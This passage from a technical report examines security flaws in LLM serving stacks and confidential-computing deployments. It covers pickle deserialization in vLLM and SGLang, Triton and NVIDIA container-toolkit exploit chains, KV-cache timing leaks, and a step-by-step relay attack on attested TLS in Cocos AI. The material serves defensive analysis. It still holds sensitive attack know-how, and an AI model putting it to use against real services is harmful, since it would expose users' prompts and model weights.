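| Shared cache | Stores intermediate results for reuse | Customers who share it cannot learn about each other's prompts |
| Logging | Records errors and usage | Other parts do not send it secrets, or only authorised people read it |

Some companies also put a gateway in front of several model services to manage keys and track usage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* describes two flaws in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that could let any user gain administrator rights in versions before 1.83.9. If such a gateway runs outside the confidential VM and handles prompts in plaintext, an attacker who controls it can read them before they reach the attested server.

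A model that is too large for one machine has to run on several. According to vLLM's *Security* page, all communication between these machines is "insecure by default", and operators must put them on an isolated network. The traffic includes the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model computes from customers' prompts and keeps for each token to avoid recomputing them.

An isolated network is a reasonable requirement for a company that runs its own servers. In a rented confidential deployment, the operator runs the network and is also the suspected attacker, so isolating the network from everyone else does not protect the prompts. The isolation assumption is therefore unmet, and the confidential VMs would have to attest one another and encrypt the traffic between them.

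### ShadowMQ: an unsafe message format in several programs

When one process sends an object to another, it converts the object to bytes and the recipient rebuilds it. Python's built-in pickle format can include instructions that the recipient executes while rebuilding the object, so an attacker who sends a malicious message can run code on the recipient's machine. Formats such as JSON and msgpack are safer because they carry mainly data.

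In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickled messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. According to Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, the connection had no authentication. The receiving process was written as if only other parts of the serving system could reach it, but ZeroMQ delivered messages from anyone who could connect.

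The researchers then found nearly identical code in other serving programs. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another with few changes, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

| Program | Identifier | Response, according to Oligo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Developers made a newer, safe engine the default |
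| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | NVIDIA added message authentication in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Modular replaced pickle with msgpack in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None listed | Developers made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | No fix |

Programs from different developers can share faults when the developers copy one another's code, so an integrator cannot safely assume that their faults are independent. The ShadowMQ flaw, for example, was in both vLLM and SGLang, so switching from vLLM to SGLang would not have avoided it.

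vLLM's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, qualifies Oligo's claim that vLLM fixed the flaw. The developers decided not to repair the old engine, V0, because the change would have been invasive and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They add that the flaw affects only deployments that split a model's calculations across several machines. The newer V1 engine is not affected, but anyone who deliberately turns V0 on still has the problem.

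A second advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), covers a related mistake in vLLM. In a multi-machine deployment, the main machine opened an internal connection on all its network interfaces. The advisory's title calls this a data exposure, but its severity score of 7.5 counts only a loss of availability, so the score alone would mislead a reader concerned with confidentiality.

A TEE would not have reduced the damage from ShadowMQ, because the worker that deserializes the hostile message runs inside the confidential VM, where prompts and weights are in plaintext. The flaw may matter more in a confidential deployment, where the hardware stops the operator from reading the VM's memory directly. The operator can still send packets to the VM, and if the worker accepts a hostile message, the operator gains access to that memory.

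### SGLang in 2026

The same message format caused further problems in SGLang in 2026. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published four advisories within five months.

| Date | Flaws | Where the problems were | Status in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | CVE-2026-3059, 3060 and 3989 | Multimodal generation, work split between machines, and a script that replays crash data | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
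| 18 May | CVE-2026-7301, 7302 and 7304 | Multimodal scheduler, file uploads and custom output processing | No patch |
| 16 July | CVE-2026-14890 | Backup system for models split into "experts" | No patch |
| 30 July | Six, from CVE-2026-15969 to 15978 | Several, including model loading, settings and image requests | No patch |

The March flaws had the same structure as ShadowMQ. CERT/CC found that two optional modules unpickled messages without checking who had sent them. In May, CERT/CC reported that the multimodal scheduler also listened on every network interface by default. An operator who had updated to 0.5.10 in response to the first advisory could therefore still be running vulnerable code elsewhere in the program.

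By July, SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) notes that pickle was still the default. Operators could disable pickle by editing a source file. In a confidential deployment, this edit changes the container image, so the model owner has to approve a new hash.

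The flaws of 30 July would worry model owners most. According to CERT/CC, one of them could let an attacker make a server running without API keys send out all its model weights, using functions meant for moving weights between machines. This could happen even if a key broker had carefully checked the server before releasing the decryption key, because the hardware protects the weights from the host but doesn't stop the server's own software from sending them out.

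Most of these flaws require an optional feature to be enabled, and the attacker has to reach the server over the network. Operators who block outside connections to internal ports would avoid many of them. But the cloud company's firewall does not protect a customer from that company, so the confidential VM needs its own firewall.

### Video decoders and model loaders in vLLM

vLLM's most serious flaw of early 2026 was in the way its front end handled video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An error message revealed memory addresses, and a bug in an outside image decoder could let an attacker write beyond the memory reserved for a picture. Together, these could let an attacker run commands on the server. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 fixed it, but only if the server ran a model that accepts video.

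The front end was designed as if the decoder could handle any file. Requiring an API key was not a reliable defence, because one route processed requests before checking the key. A TEE would not have reduced the damage in this case either, because the decoder and the customers' prompts were inside the same boundary.

Three other vLLM flaws involve the model loader. A model from a public repository such as Hugging Face may include Python code as well as weights. vLLM has a setting, *trust_remote_code*, that lets operators refuse to run such code, but the loader did not always follow it:

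- OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes a version that loaded code from the model's folder at startup without checking the setting.
- In versions from 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, two files turned the permission on regardless of the operator's choice, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*.
- Before version 0.22.0, the loader used a Python "assert" statement as a security check, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026). Python can skip such statements when it runs in optimised mode, so they make poor barriers.

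Because of these flaws, measuring a container's settings does not ensure that the software obeys them. A model owner may approve a container whose command line forbids remote code, and attestation may confirm that the policy and its hash are correct, but an affected version of vLLM can still run the code. Checking downloaded files against approved hashes would limit the damage.

### A leaked name in Triton

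Triton, the serving program that Schambach and colleagues used in EnclaveX, had a chain of flaws in which two harmless-looking functions were dangerous in combination. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, traces the flaws to the backend that runs models written in Python. One process receives the request, and another runs the model. They exchange data through a region of shared memory with a long, unique name.

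Triton also lets customers use shared memory. A client on the same machine can give Triton the name of a memory region, and Triton will read inputs from it or write outputs to it. This is faster than sending large inputs over the network.

The Python backend relied on the name of its private memory region staying secret, but an error message returned to the client could contain the full name. The public function also failed to check whether the region a client named belonged to that client. An attacker could combine the two faults to read and change messages between Triton's own processes. Wiz says this could lead to complete control of the server, but it withheld the remaining details.

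Each function worked as intended when clients behaved well. The detailed error helped with debugging, and shared memory saved time. A reviewer who tested only the error handling might have seen just a minor leak, and one who tested only the public function would have had no private name to try.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), which NVIDIA issued, lists every Triton version before 25.07 as affected and rates the severity at 8.1. Wiz reported the chain in May 2025, and NVIDIA released patches on 4 August. When the record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes another fault in Triton's handling of shared memory, which a researcher reported in July 2025.

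Memory encryption does not help here because all the processes involved are inside the confidential VM. Schambach and colleagues benchmarked EnclaveX with Triton 25.01, which is on NVIDIA's list of affected versions. Their test server held no customer data, but a company that copied the configuration and approved its hashes could get valid attestation for a vulnerable server.

### Escaping from a GPU container

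The flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit was at the boundary between the container and the machine that starts it. The toolkit gives a container access to NVIDIA GPUs by running a small program outside the container, with administrator rights, while the container is starting.

That program treated its environment variables as trusted, but the software that starts containers passed it variables from the container image, which a customer may have written. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* showed that an attacker could use a malicious image to take full control of the host this way. The environment-variable flaw in WhatsApp's AI service also let an untrusted party influence which code a trusted program loaded.

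The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixes it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* gives it a severity of 9.0. According to SC Media, Wiz analysed more than 100,000 cloud environments and estimated that about 37% could be vulnerable. That estimate counts installations, many of which may never run an untrusted image.

Whether a TEE limits the damage depends on where the toolkit runs:

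- **On the host.** The attacker gains control of the host, which puts them in the position of a hostile operator. Other customers' ordinary containers are exposed, but a confidential VM on the same machine is designed to withstand this, so the TEE would limit the damage.
- **Inside a confidential VM.** The attacker gains control of the guest operating system and can read everything in that VM. The TEE then protects nobody inside it, and the host may be unable to see what has happened.

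The second case is worse if one confidential VM holds containers from several customers or departments, as it could in Confidential AI's system. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtualisation, which Kata Containers already uses.

### Leaks through shared caches and timing

A server without these bugs can still reveal information about one customer to another. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. If the server keeps the KV cache for that text, it can skip part of the work for the next prompt that begins the same way, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. A customer who measures the delay may be able to tell whether someone else recently sent that text.

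Suppose the hospital's prompts follow a known template that ends in a patient's name and diagnosis. Another customer of the same service could guess a diagnosis, send the completed template and time the answer. A fast answer would suggest the guess was right. Encrypting the cache doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never reads the cache and only needs ordinary access to the service.

The accuracy of such an attack depends on how much the response time varies for other reasons. Suppose the first token takes 200 milliseconds on average with a cached prompt and 300 without, and both times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. An attacker who treats anything under 250 milliseconds as cached is right 84% of the time. But if the attacker tests 100 possible diagnoses and only one is in the cache, they should expect about 16 false hits among the other 99. A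 fast response would then point to the cached diagnosis only about 5% of the time.

The attacker can't reduce the error by repeating a guess, because the first attempt may put the guessed text into the cache. The attacker could try again after the server deletes the text, but only if the hospital sends it again. Longer text takes more computation, so the timing difference is larger and more reliable. A useful measurement would therefore have to include accuracy, prompt length, server load and the number of plausible guesses. No such measurement was found for a confidential AI service.

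An operator can prevent this leak by giving each customer a separate cache, or by including a secret value for each customer when looking up cached text. Either method lets a customer reuse its own cached prompts, but text that several customers send must be processed separately for each one. Cohere's Model Vault, which runs models for one customer at a time, should avoid leaks between customers, although a customer's employees might still learn about each other's prompts.

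Someone watching the network can also learn from the size and timing of encrypted packets. If a service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, the packet sizes may reveal roughly how long each token is, even though TLS hides the text. The host can watch similar patterns in the transfers between the confidential VM and the GPU. The service could reveal less by sending tokens in groups, which would delay the answer, or by adding padding, which would use more bandwidth.

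*When Agents Handle Secrets* lists leakage during token-by-token generation among six open problems for confidential AI agents. Many designs, including EnclaveX, leave this leakage out of their threat models, so a customer needs to ask the operator about caching and streaming.

### What EnclaveX removes, and what it costs

EnclaveX tries to combine the convenience of a confidential VM with the narrower protection of a single-process enclave. Schambach and colleagues describe the process in these steps:

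1. The model owner writes a policy, attests a key service that runs in its own TEE, and uploads the policy.
2. The confidential VM starts. A module in its kernel requests the GPU's attestation, and the VM submits evidence from both devices to the key service.
3. If both pass, the key service gives the kernel module a signing key.
4. The module measures the application that will run the model, signs the result and sends it to the key service.
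5. The key service releases the decryption keys only to that application.

A Kubernetes administrator who uses *kubectl exec* to open a command prompt in the VM does not receive the keys, because the command prompt is not the approved application. The same check should stop other programs in the VM from requesting the weights.

But EnclaveX doesn't remove much software from the boundary. Schambach's group says the design minimises the trusted computing base but does not report its size. The complete serving program still runs with access to prompts and weights, so an attacker who exploited the Triton flaws would have that access too. The guest kernel also remains trusted. In the tests, the SCONE runtime, which starts the application, used a "SIM" mode that relies on the VM's memory encryption and adds none of its own, so the application had no extra hardware protection against a compromised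 guest kernel.

The cost of EnclaveX itself was too small to measure during inference. The throughput benchmark used inputs and outputs of 128 tokens and batches of 1 to 64 requests. Throughput was the same, within normal variation, as in a plain confidential VM. The main cost came from confidential computing, which EnclaveX needs in any case:

| Comparison with an ordinary VM and GPU | Reported overhead |
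|---|---|
| Throughput | 35.0–62.8% |
| Time between tokens | 35.2–73.9% |
| Time to the first token | 11.2–38.3% |

Larger batches and longer inputs reduced the overhead because the GPU spent more time computing. The throughput figures are ambiguous, but at the low end they almost equal the increase in time between tokens, which suggests they measure how much faster the ordinary system was. If so, confidential mode produced about 26 to 39% fewer tokens per second. Yin and Wang measured a generally smaller loss on newer hardware, so the loss probably depends on the GPU, the model and the workload.

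Attestation of the processor and GPU took 1.1611 seconds on average, and checking the application added 0.0147 seconds. The application was a test program that only exited, so measuring a full serving program may take longer. The reported standard deviation for the application check, 0.1508 seconds, must be an error, because 100 measurements with that average cannot vary so much. The test also used a pre-production processor, skipped the check of the processor's signed evidence, and skipped GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise. The timings are therefore useful only as estimates for a complete production check.

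*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system for running AI agents that divides the software inside a confidential VM by privilege level. AMD's processors provide these levels within one VM. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages agents and the GPU runs below it, and the agents and the language model service run at the lowest level. An attacker who takes over the language model service should therefore be unable to rewrite the monitor or the rules that restrict the agents.

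Many agents share a VM partly for speed, since a separate confidential VM for each agent took about 18 seconds to start. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments. The privilege levels restrict what a compromised component can reach, but the language model service still has to read the prompts it answers. Omega's threat model assumes that validated software behaves as measured, and excludes its later compromise. A break-in like the one at NEAR AI would violate that assumption, and the attacker could still read every prompt the compromised service handled.

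## Tying the attestation to the client's connection

A hospital that has checked a server's processor, GPU and software must still make sure that its notes go to that server. The operator controls the network inside the data centre, so genuine evidence could come from a confidential VM while the hospital's encrypted connection ends at another, ordinary machine. Attested TLS is the general name for protocols that tie attestation to a TLS connection to prevent this.

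TLS shows only that the server holds the private key for its certificate, and attestation alone doesn't show who is at the other end of the connection. Developers usually link the two by putting a value from the connection, such as the server's public key, in the part of the evidence that the VM fills in itself. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that AMD's firmware signs this value without interpreting it. Evidence that contains a public key therefore doesn't prove that only the VM has the private key.

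### The keys in a TLS handshake

A handshake is the exchange of messages in which a client and a server agree on keys. In TLS 1.3, the current version, it works like this:

1. The client sends a first message, the ClientHello, with a random number and its Diffie-Hellman value gˣ.
2. The server replies with its own value, gʸ. Both sides can now calculate the shared secret gˣʸ.
3. Both sides derive handshake keys from the shared secret and the messages so far. These keys encrypt the rest of the handshake.
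4. The server sends its certificate, then a signature over the handshake (the CertificateVerify message), then a closing message called Finished.
5. Both sides derive application keys from the shared secret and all messages up to the server's Finished. These keys protect the prompts and answers.

The certificate's private key only signs the handshake, while the Diffie-Hellman values determine who can read the traffic. An attacker who has the private key can therefore substitute their own Diffie-Hellman value and still produce a valid signature.

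### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

| When the server produces the evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | TLS software needs few changes | The evidence may be old, and diversion attacks are possible |
| During the handshake ("intra-handshake") | The evidence can include the client's nonce, and the client can check it before sending any data | Diversion and relay attacks are possible |
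| After the handshake | The evidence can include a value derived from the finished session, and the client can repeat the check later | The client has to hold back its data until the check is complete |

The first approach comes from Intel. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes RA-TLS, a protocol for SGX that embeds the evidence in the server's certificate so that the TLS library needs few changes. The client can check everything locally, without contacting an attestation service during the handshake. The paper already describes relay attacks, in which a compromised machine presents another machine's properties as its own.

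Attestation during the handshake solves the problem of old evidence, because the client can send a new nonce with its first message. Attestation after the handshake needs at least one more exchange of messages, but it suits long connections better, because a check made during the handshake cannot detect an attacker who takes over the server an hour later.

### Diversion and relay attacks

In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. Suppose an attacker buys a server, starts the hospital's approved VM image on it and reads the VM's secrets with an interposer. The machine's evidence is genuine, because the approved software is running on a real processor. If the attacker can redirect the hospital's connection to this machine, the client will accept the machine unless it also checks whose machine it is.

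Ordinary TLS certificates tie a key to a domain name, but some attested designs leave out this check. For example, the client of Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, turned off the standard certificate check and relied on attestation instead. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a proposed IETF standard for attestation during the handshake.

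In a relay attack, the client accepts genuine evidence from a machine other than the one it is talking to. The attacker's machine needs no TEE, and the machine that produced the evidence may be where it should be. The TEE.fail demonstration used a borrowed GPU report in the same way.

The two attacks need different defences. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes having an organisation vouch for its machines, so that a client can reject a machine that belongs to someone else. This works against diversion. *TEE Anchor* claims it also works against relays, because a trustworthy organisation would not let anyone physically attack its machines, but that argument doesn't cover a key that leaks through a software bug.

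### A relay against Cocos AI, step by step

Before version 0.9.0, Cocos AI put a hash of the VM's public key and the client's nonce in the evidence. *TLS and TEEs*, the developers' own account by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, explains how an attacker who controls the host could get around this. In what follows, n is the nonce, K is the VM's public key and k is the matching private key.

1. The hospital's client sends n and its Diffie-Hellman value gˣ. The attacker intercepts the message.
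2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine VM and passes on n.
3. The VM generates a new key pair, k and K. The processor signs a report containing SHA3-512(K ‖ n), and the VM returns the report inside a certificate for K.
4. The attacker extracts k from the VM.
5. The attacker answers the hospital with a Diffie-Hellman value of their own, gᵃ, and the VM's certificate, and signs the handshake with k.
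6. The client checks the processor's signature, the software measurements, the hash and the signature on the handshake. All are correct.
7. The client and the attacker now share the secret gˣᵃ. The hospital sends its notes, and the attacker decrypts them.

The attack depends on step 4. Without k, the attacker can't produce the signature in step 5. Cocos AI also generated a new key pair for every connection, so the attacker had to obtain k before the client gave up waiting. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that their protocol's security rested entirely on this key staying secret. (Their diagram shows the attacker decrypting the traffic with k, but in TLS 1.3 that key only signs. The attacker can decrypt because they took part in the Diffie-Hellman exchange.)

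If the evidence contained only the nonce, the attacker could skip step 4, because the same report would fit any certificate, including one made with the attacker's own key. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) presents the attacks with and without step 4 as two separate relay attacks. The difference matters in practice because only one requires breaking into the VM.

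### Seven methods and three levels of binding

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet analysed seven values that a server might put in its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. For each method, they asked whether the following statement always holds:

If a client accepts evidence e in a session with secret u, and the server produced e in a session with secret v, then u = v.

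In the relay above, the client's secret is gˣᵃ, but the VM shares a different secret with the attacker, so the statement is false. The researchers tested the statement for three kinds of secret: the Diffie-Hellman secret (level 1), the client's handshake key (level 2) and the client's application key (level 3). A method that reaches one level also reaches the levels below it.

Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives the results of the researchers' paper, which the European security conference ESORICS accepted for 2026:

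| Method | Value in the evidence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | No | No | No |
| 3 | The early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | The server's public key | No | No | No |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | No | No | No |
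| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed repair | A new value tied to the CertificateVerify message | Yes | Yes | No |

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reproduces a March 2026 message in which the researchers first announced that all seven methods failed even level 1. In the later published results, three methods reach level 1. These three use the early exporter, a value that both sides calculate from the ClientHello. According to both the message and the published results, all seven methods allow relay attacks.

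The researchers' proposed repair adds a cryptographic value to the handshake and changes the CertificateVerify message. It reaches level 2, which they consider insufficient. The client's handshake key encrypts only the client's own Finished message, while the security of the hospital's notes depends on the application key. The server also has not yet authenticated itself when both sides derive the handshake key.

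Level 3 is hard to reach during the handshake because the application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the certificate that carries the evidence. The server would therefore need the key to produce the evidence, but it can't derive the key until the evidence exists. Sardar and colleagues say only that level 3 "may not be possible" without additional assumptions, which isn't a proof of impossibility.

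The analysis covers handshakes without pre-shared keys in which only the server authenticates itself. The researchers started from a version of the protocol that already fixed diversion attacks, to show that relay attacks would remain. They report that other IETF participants reproduced the findings, some with their own models and a working attack. But they have not released attack code and took no data from a live system, so the public evidence consists mostly of formal models and the vendors' acknowledgements.

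### CVE-2026-33697 and the advisories that followed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to the vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges the report |
| 11 January 2026 | The researchers inform the IETF |
| 27 February | Cocos AI's developers publish their account |
| 23–26 March | Cocos AI publishes an advisory (severity 7.8 out of 10), and CVE-2026-33697 appears (7.5) |
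| 9–10 July | Privasys acknowledges the flaw in its versions of two TLS libraries |
| 17–22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype is declared vulnerable and archived |
| 23 July | The authors of the affected IETF draft withdraw it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast (7.4) |
| 16 August | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories (9.1 each) |
| 24 August | Edgeless Systems publishes a second advisory (9.0–10.0) |
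| 3–6 September | Privasys publishes seven advisories and moves to attestation after the handshake |

The CVE applies to Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. To exploit it, an attacker has to extract the server's temporary private key, according to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a copy of the record. Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the prototype of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, used the same combination of nonce and public key as Cocos AI.

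Two of the later advisories concern how Cocos AI's client checked the evidence. One says the client could accept Intel evidence tied to the wrong session. The other says it could accept AMD evidence in which the value tying it to the connection was empty or missing. In the second case, an attacker would presumably not need a stolen key, even if the protocol itself were sound, because the client would have no value to compare with the connection.

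Sardar and colleagues argue from the number and severity of these records that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. Their count of 14 overstates the number of separate flaws. Three records describe the original Cocos AI flaw, and one of those is an EU copy of the CVE. Five Privasys records describe the same missing link between evidence and session in different software. Edgeless Systems' most severe advisory concerns container policies that failed to detect some substituted images, which is a serious problem but not a flaw in attested TLS.

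Their comparison of severity scores is also weak evidence. They compare the CVE's 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked and no score for TEE.fail. But the Fabricked score left out the loss of confidentiality, and TEE.fail has no score because AMD and Intel treat it as out of scope. The scores depend as much on what each scorer decided to include as on how much damage an attacker could do.

### Meta's Private Processing

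Until August 2026, the researchers listed Meta's design under method 1, in which the evidence contains only the client's TLS nonce. With that method, someone who controlled Meta's servers could relay evidence without stealing a key. By September, the researchers listed Meta's "updated spec" under method 6.

Meta's current specification supports the later classification. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated on 20 October 2026, describes what happens when a phone connects:

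1. A program in the confidential VM generates a new key pair.
2. The program collects a bundle of data that includes a nonce from the phone's ClientHello.
3. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the public key and a hash of the bundle.
4. The VM puts the report in a self-signed certificate and sends it to the phone.
5. The phone checks the report, the nonce and the public key before it sends any request.

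An attacker would therefore have to obtain the VM's private key during the connection, as with Cocos AI. Matching the public key binds the report to the key that signs the handshake. Meta describes this as "binding the report to the session", which is too strong because the session also depends on other secrets.

Sardar had also objected in March that Meta's use of the ordinary TLS nonce did not show that the evidence was new. This objection is less convincing than the one about relays, because a TLS client is supposed to choose a new random number for every handshake. The white paper does not make clear whether Meta still uses that number or a separate nonce.

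Other parts of Meta's design limit some attacks. Its public log includes the identities of authorised machines and certificates for individual processors. If phones require a log entry for the processor they connect to, they should reject a machine that an attacker runs elsewhere. This check would not stop a relay, in which the evidence comes from one of Meta's authorised machines. Meta also sends connections through an outside company that hides users' internet addresses, which would make it harder for an attacker to choose whose messages to intercept.

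The same protocol protects connections between Meta's own servers, such as the one between the program that receives a request and the language models that process it. A relay on one of these connections might expose messages even if the phone had connected to the right machine.

Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to the CVE. Sardar writes in a conference abstract that "the vendors" acknowledged the relay attacks, but the detailed timeline lists no acknowledgement from Meta. In September, the researchers still considered both Meta's service and Contrast vulnerable. Meta's October specification still ties the evidence to a public key and a nonce, not to the session's keys.

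### How much a stolen key adds

The main argument against alarm is that the researchers broke a way of combining two protocols. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that they did not break the processors or the signatures on the evidence. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but he is right about this. News headlines suggesting that the core of confidential computing was broken overstated the research. But the distinction should only partly reassure the hospital, which relies on the protocol to learn where its notes are going.

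A stronger objection is that an attacker who can read a private key from a confidential VM's memory, as the relay attack requires, can often read the prompts there too, and then has little need for a relay. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, extracting the key takes physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack. Sardar and colleagues emphasise that the attack works "even without physical access". The two statements are compatible because some side-channel attacks run entirely in software.

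The relay adds most when the key leaks but the rest of the memory does not. There are several ways this could happen:

- A software bug might reveal a small piece of memory that includes the key, as the error messages in vLLM and Triton revealed addresses and names.
- Someone outside the VM might have a copy of the key, for instance because an operator generated it and supplied it when the service started.
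- The VM might generate a predictable key. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, CVE-2025-62626, that could make a hardware instruction return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They do not claim that this exposed the keys of any attested TLS service.

A key that stays in use for weeks is also more dangerous than one that lasts for a single connection. An attacker who steals a long-lived key during a brief break-in can keep using it after the operator has repaired the server. Cocos AI and Meta reduce this risk by generating a key for each connection.

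Better protection for the key would help regardless of the protocol. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) recommends using an SVSM, a small module that runs in the VM with more privileges than the guest operating system. An attacker who took over the guest would then find it harder to copy the key, but could still read any prompts that passed through the guest.

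These cases make the flaw worth fixing, but nobody has published a measurement of how often such keys leak. Designs that put only a nonce in the evidence need urgent replacement, because an attacker can relay that evidence without a leaked key. If the evidence also includes a fresh public key, the attacker must first get past another defence.

### Binding the evidence to the session

Cocos AI's repair in version 0.9.0 waits until the handshake is complete. TLS has a function called an exporter that lets both sides derive an additional value from a session's secrets. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, define the new value in the evidence as:

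B = H(K ‖ Exporter(label, n))

As before, K is the server's public key and n is the client's nonce. H is a hash function, and the label is a fixed text that identifies the purpose.

In the relay described earlier, the attacker has one session with the client and another with the VM. The client and the VM each calculate B from their own session with the attacker. The two exporter values differ, so the client rejects the evidence even if the attacker has stolen k. To make the values match, the attacker would have to give both sessions the same secrets and messages, which TLS 1.3 is designed to prevent.

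Oina and Miladinovic describe the result as level 2 binding and as the state of the art for attestation within the handshake. But their diagram shows the client requesting evidence after the handshake, so the design is better described as post-handshake attestation. They present no formal analysis of the new protocol to support the claimed level, although the developers had earlier said they planned one.

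*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) takes a different approach with a system called TLSLatch. It puts a hash of the server's Diffie-Hellman value gʸ in the evidence:

b = H(server tag, group, gʸ)

The group identifies the type of Diffie-Hellman exchange. The client calculates the same hash from the server's reply. If an attacker replaces the server's gʸ with its own gᵃ, the client's hash no longer matches the one in the evidence. If the attacker passes on the genuine gʸ, the client accepts the evidence, but the attacker cannot calculate the shared secret because it does not know y. An attacker therefore needs more than the certificate's private key to carry out a relay attack.

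TLSLatch works with existing TLS libraries because it observes the handshake from inside the VM. It must identify which local connection produced gʸ, and it trusts the guest kernel and the TLS software to generate and use the secret properly. Sardar and colleagues argue that the evidence must include a shared secret to prevent relays, whereas gʸ is public. TLSLatch is not among their seven methods, so their results neither confirm nor refute its security claim.

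Van Lare proposes a third approach, in which a service attests each TEE and then gives it a shared secret for authenticating its connections. A machine that failed attestation would not have the secret, so it could not impersonate one that passed. But the service still has to deliver the secret to the right TEE, which again requires a connection tied to the attestation. If several TEEs share a secret, a leak from one would let an attacker impersonate the others.

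### The IETF working group

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a common protocol. Its chairs introduced the charter at a meeting in Montreal in November 2025, according to the minutes (IETF, *SEAT*, 2025). The group has since adopted *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), but that document does not define a protocol.

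The main proposals were still individual drafts in September 2026. The document list in IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* includes *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, dated 19 September, which exchanges evidence after the handshake, much as Cocos AI now does. Sardar co-wrote it, so he has a stake in the debate. He believes the proposal can reach level 3, but his conference abstract describes its formal analysis as still under way.

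The rival proposal, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), sends evidence during the handshake and allows further checks afterwards. Sardar and colleagues say its current version still permits relay attacks because the value in the evidence does not come from a shared secret. They accept that the later checks may prevent the attack, but argue that the checks during the handshake then add complexity without adding security. Attesting the server immediately after the handshake would also protect the client's first prompt, provided the client sends nothing until the check succeeds.

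## Formal verification across component boundaries

Researchers found the relay attacks on attested TLS by searching a model of the protocol with ProVerif. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, points out that Meta's design was still vulnerable after Trail of Bits had reviewed it without formal methods. He helped find the flaw, so he has an interest in the comparison, but a ProVerif search can cover far more message sequences than a human reviewer. Its results apply only to the parts of the system included in the model, and most published models cover only one component.

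### How ProVerif and Tamarin search for attacks

ProVerif and Tamarin both treat messages as formulas, not as strings of bits. The formula enc(m, k) stands for message m encrypted with key k, and the only rule about it is dec(enc(m, k), k) = m. So anyone who has k can recover m, and anyone else learns nothing about m. The attacker controls the network and can read, drop, reorder or alter messages and build new ones from what they have learned.

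The modeller describes each party's behaviour as a set of rules. A device D that reports its measurements might have this one:

receive nonce n → record Sent(D, n, m) → send m with D's signature on (n, m)

The modeller then states the desired property as a relation between recorded events, called a correspondence:

Accepted(R, D, n, m) at time i, and D's key is honest ⇒ Sent(D, n, m) at some time j < i

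If a requester R accepts measurements m as coming from an honest device D, then D sent them earlier in response to the same nonce. D is honest if it generated its signing key and nobody else has that key. Without this condition, an attacker with the key could sign false measurements.

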